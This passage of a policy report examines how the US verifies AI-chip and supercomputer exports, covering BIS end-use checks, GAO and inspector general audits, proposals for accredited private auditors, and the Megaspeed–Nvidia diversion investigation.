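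Commerce did not choose the 104 computers it checked at random. Two-thirds of the unchecked computers were in China, where officials were particularly concerned about military links, and the good results from elsewhere were not evidence about those computers. The same results from a random sample would have been reassuring. If ten of the 390 computers had been diverted, checks on a random 104 would have missed all ten only about 4 per cent of the time, assuming that a visit always reveals a diversion.

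The inspectors' instructions were sensible and remain so. Inspectors had to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask whether anyone used the machine remotely and for what purpose, and consider whether security at the site seemed too strict for an ordinary business. Even so, Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told the Senate that such visits, as traditionally conducted, "do not verify computer end use". The visits were good for detecting and deterring the physical diversion of a machine.

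Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not name any other check it had missed because of the visits, and had no analysis showing when they would become impossible. Commerce's broader point was still reasonable, because a threshold set in 1997 would soon have covered ordinary office computers.

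Members of Congress proposed opposite remedies. A House bill, the *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1999), would have stopped computer exports to certain countries until Commerce carried out the required checks. Later bills would have repealed the checks (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Congress did not repeal them, and section 1213 was still in the Code in April 2026.

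The section 1213 duty came to cover fewer exports because the threshold kept rising. By 2002 it stood at 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original level. In 2006 the president introduced a new formula and a new threshold. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. BIS reported no checks under section 1213 in 2022 or 2023, saying it had issued no licences for the computers concerned. The 2025 edition of its report does not mention the section.

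Congress required the president to report on three things before raising the control threshold for high-performance computers: whether similar computers were available abroad, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* concludes that the July 1999 report did not fully meet these requirements. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reaches the same conclusion about the February 2006 report. The Defense Department replied that a complete list of military uses was impractical because computers were changing so fast. That may have been true, but GAO noted that the report did not mention the difficulty or show that the administration had asked Congress to change the law.

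A similar duty for AI chips would need a different design. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China would fill about 110,000 servers at eight chips each, far more than BIS could visit individually. But BIS could still give Congress a list of what it had licensed and what had arrived, check a random sample, and explain every check it failed to complete. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some American-owned data centres abroad would supply part of the list. Congress could also set the sample size in the law, so that raising a performance threshold would not reduce the number of checks to zero.

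## Independent audits as evidence

BIS can report to Congress how many end-use checks it completed, but the total does not show whether its officers did them properly. Someone outside the bureau has to read the files to determine that.

Auditors may count the servers at a site, check whether BIS made its visits and acted on the results, or conduct a compliance audit, which checks whether a company screened its customers and kept proper records. A seller can pass a compliance audit even if the servers it sold are already in China, and BIS can file every report on time even if its officers failed to notice that a server was a dummy.

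All three kinds are commonly called "independent". Whether they are depends on who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access and who may publish:

| | Audit of the goods | Audit of the agency's checking | Audit of a company's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the seller or owner | The taxpayer | Usually the company |
| Who sets the scope | Whoever commissions it | The auditor or Congress | The company, or BIS after a violation |
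| Who grants access | The owner and, in practice, the host government | The agency, under a legal duty | The company |
| Who may publish | Whoever commissions it | The auditor, often after redactions | The company |

Public auditors have the strongest position. GAO works for Congress. Inspectors general work inside the departments they audit, and the president can dismiss them, but the law lets them choose their own audits and see the departments' records.

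A company normally hires its own compliance auditor, as Microsoft hired the law firm that reviewed its Israeli contracts. BIS sometimes requires such an audit. The National Law Review describes a settlement in which BIS suspended a fine for two years and required the company to have its exports audited by an unaffiliated third party, which the company itself would hire and pay.

NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that these audits are only as reliable as the documents they are based on. An auditor who finds a signed end-use certificate in every file has confirmed only that the seller collected certificates. Avellar and Grunewald rate independent audits of customer checks "medium", the same rating they give the checks.

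### The Russia and Belarus audit

In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published an audit of BIS's efforts to keep American goods out of Russia and Belarus. BIS had made 676 end-use checks relating to the two countries in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors read the files on all the unfavorable and unverified checks and on 25 favorable ones picked by judgment, 157 in total. They also interviewed the eight specialists who select the checks, and their supervisors.

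BIS's case-management system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks (71 per cent). Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of these, but they could find no documents for seven, not even the officer's trip report.

The 71 per cent applies only to the files the auditors read, not to all 676 checks. Unfavorable and unverified checks made up 84 per cent of those files but only 20 per cent of all checks. Based on the audit alone, the share of all checks for which the system lacked records could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if every unread file was complete, to 93 per cent, if every unread file was incomplete. The audit provides the least evidence about favorable checks, which are the ones that reassure people.

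A supervisor decides the final rating of each check, but specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping papers when they submitted one. In those cases the supervisor based the rating on the officer's summary. A missing photograph does not prove that the officer was careless.

The sample is much better evidence of what BIS did after a bad result, because the auditors read every such file. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. After an unverified check, BIS is supposed to put the parties on its internal watch list within days, but it did so on time in only 26 of 94 cases, and the longest delay was 706 days. Specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them, and had not added another 15 at all. One officer reported that a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had not replied and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for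 the public Unverified List, but the specialist did not nominate it.

The auditors also asked how BIS decides what to check. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists kept no record of the analysis behind their choices, so nobody can reconstruct why BIS chose the buyers it visited.

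Much of this had already appeared in a 2020 audit, which found that specialists used different methods to select checks, that some checks did not match the targeting criteria, and that others had stayed open for years without a final rating. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data in the system, not how to find a risky shipment. An agency's agreement with a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that it will fix the problem, and someone has to verify later whether it did.

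BIS accepted four of the six new recommendations. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush visits. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. BIS also said that it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad during the period.

In its defence, BIS wrote that almost 20 per cent of the checks were "non-favorable", meaning either unfavorable or unverified. Only 5.6 per cent were unfavorable. In their summary of the letter, the auditors mistakenly wrote that nearly 20 per cent had "unfavorable outcomes". A reader who sees only the summary will believe that BIS found signs of a violation more than three times as often as it did. The auditors printed BIS's full letter at the back of their report, so readers can use it to correct the error.

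### The China and Hong Kong audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers post-shipment visits to buyers in China and Hong Kong. The bureau approved 642 of these visits in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The auditors found 99 cases still open in its system, including 23 in which nobody had made the visit.

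Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists had not submitted the results within the five or ten days that BIS allows. Half had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not opened investigative leads for five checks, and for 13 it had not added Chinese parties with bad results to its watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to look up each check to see whether it is overdue.

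No other public source gives this kind of information. BIS's annual report for 2025 counts completed checks, so a visit that BIS approved and then forgot would not appear in it. A legislator would have to already know about the backlog to ask about it in a briefing.

The public version of the audit gives the value of the 23 unvisited shipments by category, but the auditors blacked out the categories at BIS's request, so readers can't tell what the shipments contained. Their total value was $1.75 million, enough to buy about six of the servers in the Earthmade indictment, which cost about $280,000 each. If the values are correct, the shipments may have included a few AI servers but not a large consignment.

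The auditors compared the 642 visits with 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over the same five years, or about one visit for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes checks on controlled exports look rarer than they are, because the larger figure counts exports of every kind, most of which are uncontrolled. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, saying that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that others, such as farm produce, carry too little risk to justify a visit.

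In 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, a published ratio of 0.0097 per cent. Nobody can work out from this ratio how many shipments of AI chips BIS checked. If 2,000 of the exports contained advanced chips, for example, BIS could have checked anywhere from none of them to almost 9 per cent.

A separate figure for chips would still leave out much of the problem. In the Supermicro and Earthmade cases, prosecutors allege that the servers went to China through third countries, and the 642 visits do not include any to buyers in Malaysia.

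BIS disputed the audit's main conclusion, that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China and Hong Kong. It replied that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The objection is fair, because the auditors examined how BIS managed these checks but not its investigations, its penalties or, in this audit, how it chose which shipments to check. Their narrower finding, that BIS did not monitor the checks effectively, is well supported. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

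### Who makes the checks

In February 2025 GAO reported on a conflict of interest inside the Commerce Department. Its review covers firearms, most of which moved from the State Department's export controls to Commerce's in 2020. Where BIS has no officer, it sometimes asks for help from Commerce's International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes American exports. An ITA officer may introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to judge whether that distributor is trustworthy.

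ITA officers conducted 14 firearms checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, about 5 per cent of the total. In 11 of the 14, the officer who conducted or helped with the check was also responsible for recruiting local businesses to attend an American gun trade show. In two, the officer registered the buyer as a delegate to the show while completing the check. GAO does not report that any of these officers gave a false rating, but an unfavorable rating would have worked against their main job.

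BIS had no written agreement with ITA and asked for these checks as a "favor". At least twice, local embassy employees conducted firearms checks on their own, which BIS policy forbids except in extraordinary circumstances. Neither BIS nor the ITA staff GAO interviewed had known about these cases.

These numbers are small, and they don't show that the same thing happens with AI servers. BIS's own officers abroad make most of its checks. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations, but denied that BIS officers also have a conflict when they help promote trade. GAO replied that an officer who accompanies a delegation of foreign buyers to the United States may later have to inspect one of them.

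GAO also tried to determine whether the checks were on time. BIS wants officers to visit within 14 days of a request for a pre-license check. These checks took an average of 159 days from opening to closing, but BIS's system did not record the date of the visit, so BIS could not readily tell whether a delay was due to a late visit or to a supervisor not reading the report.

GAO's June 2025 review of BIS also looked at staffing. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, intended to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022. BIS never mentioned the plan in its budget requests for those years, and the employees who worked on it have since left. BIS's funding rose by 52 per cent after inflation between 2013 and 2024, but 104 of its 182 additional posts went to a new office that protects American communications and computing supply chains, which is separate from export control work.

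BIS told the inspector general that a shortage of officers limits its checks. That reply is weakened because BIS has refused to work out how many checks it needs and has no long-term plan showing how many officers they would take. Congress therefore cannot tell how many officers BIS needs beyond the 11 it has.

The other departments have trouble getting information from BIS partly because BIS processes licence applications on an unclassified system and the departments use a classified one. GAO recommended that BIS give the reviewers ready access to all relevant information. Commerce agreed, and also agreed to produce a long-term workforce plan.

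### Delay, redaction and what auditors can see

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General audits the monitoring of weapons, not dual-use goods, but its reports show how much the evidence depends on who may publish it. Its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed the stricter checks for especially sensitive weapons. Defense News (2025) reports that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the items subject to these checks, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

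The Pentagon could account for only 44 per cent, but the other 56 per cent had not necessarily gone missing. The redactions make it impossible to identify the weapons involved, according to The Jerusalem Post, so readers cannot judge how serious the gap was.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's (2024) audit of monitoring in Ukraine found that the share of sensitive weapons with overdue inventories fell from 60 per cent in June 2023 to 12 per cent in May 2024. Part of the improvement came from Ukraine reporting on its own stocks, which made the Pentagon's records more complete but also more dependent on the recipient's reports. The public version of the audit omits the number of weapons. For Iraq, the page for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Sensitive Equipment* (2024) gives only the audit's objective, so the public cannot read the findings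 without a freedom of information request.

Even a fully public audit arrives late:

| Audit | Most recent checks or data | Published | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS checks, Russia and Belarus | September 2023 | May 2026 | 31 months |
| BIS checks, China and Hong Kong | September 2024 | June 2026 | 21 months |
| BIS checks on firearms | September 2023 | February 2025 | 16 months |
| Weapons monitoring in Israel | November 2024 | December 2025 | 13 months |

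The inspector general spent two years on the Russia audit, and BIS then took three months to respond to the draft. The auditors had also planned to assess how BIS punishes violations, but they dropped that part because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened, and a case generally takes four or five years.

More recent allegations have not yet been audited. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, an anonymous former official says that BIS enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that Commerce directors did nothing. An inspector general could test this claim better than a reporter, because any visits should have left ratings, trip reports and leads, or obvious gaps in the records. But if an audit took as long as the two Commerce audits, the public might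 not have an answer until 2028.

Auditors are also limited by the records they read. For both Commerce audits, they interviewed BIS staff and examined its guidance and files, but their stated methods do not include revisiting any site. If an officer mistook dummy servers for real ones but filed a thorough report on time, the auditors would count that as a well-run check. They are good at finding visits that BIS did not make or follow up, but can say very little about what a buyer was doing with the equipment, since the officers themselves seldom saw that.

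### Accredited private auditors

Public auditors examine BIS's end-use checks but do not conduct additional ones. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS lacked the money to conduct enough of these checks. The subcommittee also recommended that a third party check companies' export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction "inadequate"*.

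In March 2026 Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed using private firms to inspect the goods themselves. Under the scheme described in Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, an importer of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would submit an audit plan for BIS's approval, inspect sites at random and report any sign of a violation to it. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of a licence. It could also exempt importers who hired an auditor from needing a licence, which would give them a reason to hire one. Accounting firms, testing companies and manufacturers could apply to become auditors. But a manufacturer that audited its own customers would not be independent, because it would be checking its own sales.

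Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit large sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre. But even at ten times the cost, audits would add only 0.05 per cent to the price of the chips.

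A bigger worry is that audits could miss small sites. If auditors make 70 inspections a month and choose sites in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 7,000 of the million chips has a 0.7 per cent chance of selection each time. Over six months, or 420 inspections, its chance of at least one visit is 1 − 0.993^420, or about 95 per cent. For a site with 700 chips, the chance is only about 25 per cent. A smuggler who knew this would spread purchases over many small sites, so auditors would also need a minimum rate of visits to small sites. The calculation also assumes that a visit always exposes a diversion, but Supermicro's auditors were allegedly shown dummies meant to hide one.

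The main objection is that an auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please it. Good experimental evidence for this comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year field experiment there, the economist Michael Greenstone and his colleagues found that auditors under the usual arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher.

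For some plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly listed far fewer plants as compliant. They were still private firms, so the problem lay mainly in who chose and paid them.

A study of factory audits provides similar evidence. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside auditors did. But the brand was the suppliers' customer and had its reputation to protect. A chip seller's own auditors would be inspecting the seller's customers, so they might well be more lenient.

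Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, BIS could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its approved plan. A firm that lost its accreditation would lose all its export clients at once, which should matter more to it than pleasing any one of them. The threat works only if BIS finds out about bad audits, which it could do by repeating a random 5 per cent of inspections. An auditor that had falsified 20 reports would have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of having at least one rechecked. Rechecking at that rate would require about 42 repeat visits a year for every million chips.

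The importer would still choose the auditor, however, and firms would compete for its business. Aarne and Grunewald expect this competition to produce cheaper and better methods, but it could equally reward the least thorough firm. BIS could keep most of the benefit by accrediting several firms, setting the fee and assigning one to each importer, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Food exporters already work with a similar scheme. *Approved auditor information*, from Australia's Department of Agriculture, describes how the government approves private auditors to inspect food exporters. Applicants must pass a police check, declare any conflicts of interest, and not be employees of the business they inspect. The department does not regard payment for an audit as a conflict of interest in itself, but the results from Gujarat make that position hard to accept without further safeguards. Importing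 countries can insist on stricter rules, and for meat going to the United States, only the department's own employees may do the audit.

No accreditation system for export auditors existed when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper in September 2026. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to set one up, and six to 14 people to run it. The auditors would mainly establish who has the chips and whether any have gone to a prohibited destination, and would largely not examine what the chips are used for.

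## Weighing the channels against each other: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the hardware went to China. They have announced no charges against the company, which denies wrongdoing.

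BIS, the Singapore police, Nvidia, intelligence officials, Congress and Megaspeed have all given some account of the matter. Many of these accounts are about different questions, though they seem to clash.

### The record so far

Most of the government's dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) dates the statement to 16 November 2026, while MeriTalk says the departments posted it on the 17th.

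| Date | Event or account | Produced by | Question it bears on | What the producer stood to gain | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Inquiry opened; visit to a Malaysian data centre in September | BIS | Location | Credit for finding a violation | Both through the press at first; the government confirmed the inquiry in November 2026 |
| May 2025 | Request for Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales | BIS, with records from Nvidia | User, and how many chips should exist | Nvidia wanted to keep selling and avoid penalties | Request yes, records no |
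| June 2025 | End-use check in Singapore and interview with the chief executive | BIS and Singapore police | User; location only if servers were there | Progress in their own investigations | Check yes, rating no |
| By June 2025 | Visits to Malaysian data centres, then the "no sell" decision | Nvidia | Location | Revenue if it sold, protection from liability if it stopped | Through testimony only |
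| Autumn 2025 to November 2026 | Dispute over the Entity List | Several departments | Risk of diversion | Each wanted its own policy to prevail | Through the press and one minister's remarks |
| December 2025 | Statement that reviews found no illicit transfer | Megaspeed | Location | Customers, supplies and its reputation | Statement yes, reviews no |
| May 2026 | Memo on national security concerns | Secretary of State Marco Rubio | User | Support for tougher action | No, classified |
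| 12 November 2026 | Inventory commissioned from a law firm | Megaspeed | Location | Relief from suspicion | Announcement only |
| 16–17 November 2026 | Joint statement | Commerce and Justice | None directly; it dates the investigation | An answer to criticism of the delay | Yes |
| 23 November 2026 | Entity List notice | BIS and other departments | Risk of diversion | An end to the same criticism | Notice yes, evidence no |
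| 12 November to 3 December 2026 | Requests for records, and testimony | Legislators and Nvidia executives | Location, and what Nvidia knew | Political credit for legislators; protection from liability for executives | Partly |

None of these items answers the question of use. Nobody has published evidence of what Megaspeed's customers were computing.

### Where the chips are

In September 2024 a BIS officer visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia because the company was buying so much. Three people familiar with the inspection told the New York Times that officials were worried because some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes and the company could ship it elsewhere once the officer had left. Officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of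 the newspaper's report, adds that officials passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that the June 2025 check took place in Singapore. Megaspeed had put its chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Unless it also kept servers at its Singapore premises, the officers could question its managers and read its files but could not count its chips.

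Nvidia's staff visited the Malaysian data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the staff had reported no evidence of diversion and that some equipment was still boxed and awaiting installation. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that he attributed the "no sell" decision to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

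Nvidia's finding is consistent with its decision to stop selling. Its staff had seen no sign of diversion in the equipment they were able to examine, but they could not examine the rest, which is why the company stopped selling. For over a year the public heard only the finding, and anyone relying on it would have been much more reassured than Nvidia's own lawyer was.

Huang gave such assurances before the decision too. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes him as saying on 17 May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", the same month BIS asked for the Megaspeed records. Engadget reports his testimony that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". He has also acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive that he did not disclose to Nvidia's board or the government,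 which is another reason not to treat him as a disinterested witness about Megaspeed.

BIS and Nvidia both mention boxes in their accounts. New servers arrive in boxes, and a data centre waiting for power or cooling may store them for months. But if the boxes that Nvidia's team could not inspect had been there since September 2024, Megaspeed would have to explain why it had left such expensive chips idle while buying more. Comparing the serial numbers recorded on the two occasions would show whether they were the same boxes, but not whether the chips were inside.

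In December 2025, Megaspeed issued its own account in response to a Bloomberg article. NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* quotes the company as saying that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over the previous six months, and that these inspections had "confirmed that there has been no evidence of any violations". The passages quoted include nothing about unopened boxes or Nvidia's refusal to sell. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* reports that by November 2026 none of the three had publicly confirmed Megaspeed's account.

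The accounts conflict here. Megaspeed cites Nvidia's review as proof that it is compliant, but Huang describes a review that Megaspeed did not let Nvidia finish.

Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and had received no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. His statement is compatible with Megaspeed's claim, since officials can inspect a site without opening a formal investigation. It is also compatible with diversion, because sending a chip on to China might break American law without breaking Malaysia's.

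At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that placed some of Megaspeed's chips in Shanghai, according to IANS. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. Serial numbers read from machines in Shanghai and matched to Nvidia's sales records would be far better evidence than either statement, because they would show that the chips had moved. Investigators would still have to find out who moved them.

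Megaspeed's latest step, a census of its chips, could in principle show where they are. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that on 12 November 2026 the company announced that an American law firm would lead this "comprehensive census" and independently verify its compliance. Since Megaspeed hired the firm, this is not an independent audit, but it could still produce good evidence. For that, the firm would have to start from Nvidia's list of everything sold to Megaspeed, directly or through resellers, rather than from the chips on hand. It would also have to count all the sites at the same time, so that nobody could move servers between them, and let investigators repeat part of the count.

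### Who ran the company and who used its chips

Megaspeed was previously 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. Corporate filings described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* show that Alice Huang was a director from March to November 2023. Yet BIS agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left in August 2025. The dates can all be right, because a person can run a company without being a director. A seller who screened only the registered directors in 2024 would have missed her.

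Her role matters in identifying the user because American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Axios reported that in May 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received Rubio's classified memo, which set out national security concerns about her and Megaspeed. MeriTalk cites a CNN report that officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. The attorney general said that investigators had not reached a conclusion.

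Even if the suspicion is correct, it is evidence about who might have influenced Megaspeed and does not show that any chips left Malaysia. It would, however, be a good reason to insist on opening the boxes.

Chinese companies could also have used the chips remotely. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China this way. According to The Straits Times, one of the firms that BIS listed alongside Megaspeed belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. The newspaper did not report what the arrangement was for, so it is a reason to investigate whether Alibaba used the chips, but not proof that it did.

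If the census finds every chip in its proper place, Megaspeed's denial of illicit transfers would be correct, but Chinese customers might still have been using most of the chips. Someone who says "the chips never went to China" and someone who says "Chinese companies had the chips" may therefore agree on the facts. Whether such rentals were lawful before the November 2026 rule is disputed.

### The dispute inside the government

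IBTimes UK, citing Axios, reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025. People familiar with the discussions said he resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. He explained the delay by saying "Commerce has the pen", according to the Financial Express.

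Ten days later BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies. The Straits Times article *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the notice as citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing products. The notice does not specify the products or their intended recipients.

As with DeepSeek, the delay is poor evidence of a weak case, because the reported objection concerned trade with China. The listing is also poor evidence that the case had become stronger, because it followed days of public criticism and the notice contains no new facts about any shipment. Megaspeed's denial of past violations and the government's judgement about risk can both be right.

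BIS has previously listed companies for "dilatory or evasive conduct" during end-use checks, according to a Federal Register notice. Megaspeed's apparent reluctance over the boxes might have supported such a listing if BIS officers, rather than Nvidia's staff, had encountered it. Huang said he did not know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was stopping sales. Nvidia and the department may each have held information that would have made the other's more alarming.

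Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the listing was too narrow because it lacked a footnote used in earlier cases to cover foreign-made chips. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate worldwide rule already covers such chips. Outsiders can settle most of this argument by reading the regulations, but they can't determine what was in the boxes that way.

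The joint statement is less informative than its detailed dates suggest. According to The Legal 500, the departments gave no reason for Nvidia's "no sell" decision and did not mention the Entity List. They mentioned 17 defendants charged in six other smuggling investigations, but according to RedState, none was identified as a Megaspeed defendant. Those cases show the departments' general activity but are not evidence about Megaspeed.

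McGuire also said Megaspeed had kept buying chips after June 2025, and asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it did not, Nvidia could truthfully say it had stopped selling to Megaspeed while the subsidiaries continued to receive chips. Nvidia's sales records, broken down by subsidiary and date, would show whether this happened.

Accounts also differ on whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. The company contacted BIS investigators directly in August 2025 to ask for a meeting. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department took over the case after Nvidia's general counsel had been in touch, and that the department later asked BIS to pause its work. A person familiar with the Commerce investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. Outlook India notes that none of the congressional inquiries has established improper influence. The order of events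 alone does not prove influence, since the Justice Department would normally lead a criminal case anyway.

### What Congress has found out

In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). The department later said it had already opened an investigation in 2024. Cotton may not have known, or he may have wanted to put pressure on the department. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, also reported in October 2025 that Commerce officials were investigating the company, but the department did not give its own account until November 2026.

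On 12 November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal told Lutnick to preserve documents about Nvidia's exports. A week later, two House Democrats asked for papers on Nvidia's contacts with investigators, to be delivered by 1 December. Such papers could be very good evidence because officials wrote them before they knew that anyone outside would ask for them.

So far Congress has mostly obtained testimony. Jensen Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, behind closed doors, and the descriptions that followed did not agree:

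- Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips, but had not specifically said that they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).
- Several lawmakers said he had admitted that Nvidia chips were smuggled, without saying that Megaspeed was involved, according to The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).
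- The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in a press release that he had refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials, CBS News reports.

Huang's acknowledgement of smuggling in open session two days later removed most of the uncertainty about his position. Until the committees release a transcript of the closed interview, as they plan to, a quotation from it is evidence of what one participant remembers or chose to repeat.

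Teter testified behind closed doors on 2 December. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* quotes Meeks as saying that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, and that Teter had replied that "it really wasn't him". If that is accurate, the two men contradict each other. This matters because a company's assurance that it has found no diversion is worth less if nobody there was clearly responsible for looking.

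Lutnick has agreed to testify on 17 December, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear. Senators could ask him how the June 2025 check was rated and how many chips, if any, the officers saw.

### What a favorable visit is worth

Megaspeed's defence rests on inspections that supposedly found nothing wrong. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much such a result should reassure anyone. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for Megaspeed.

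Suppose that 10 per cent of companies like this one divert chips. A visit gives a favorable result 95 per cent of the time if all is well, with the rest lost to muddled paperwork and the like. If the company is diverting chips, the visit still gives a favorable result 50 per cent of the time. The probability of diversion after a favorable visit is then:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.05 ÷ 0.905, or about 5.5 per cent

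The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 companies, of which 100 divert chips and 900 do not. Of these, 50 diverters and 855 others receive a favorable result, so 50 of the 905 companies with favorable results are diverters.

Now suppose that companies can stage a convincing room, as prosecutors say happened with the Supermicro replicas, and that 90 per cent of diverters pass. Then 90 diverters and 855 others receive a favorable result, and the probability that a company with that result is a diverter is 90 ÷ 945, or about 9.5 per cent. The visit costs the same and produces the same rating as before, but it barely lowers the probability from the original 10 per cent.

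| Illustrative evidence | Chance of it if diverting | Chance of it if not | Probability of diversion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favorable visit | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |
| One favorable visit, staging possible | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Two independent favorable visits | 25% | 90% | 3.0% |
| Refusal to open boxes | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The last row assumes that honest companies occasionally refuse too, perhaps because the boxes belong to a customer. Even so, a refusal raises the probability of diversion from 10 to 40 per cent, a much larger change than the drop after a favorable visit. A supplier could sensibly stop selling at 40 per cent, though that is too low for a criminal conviction.

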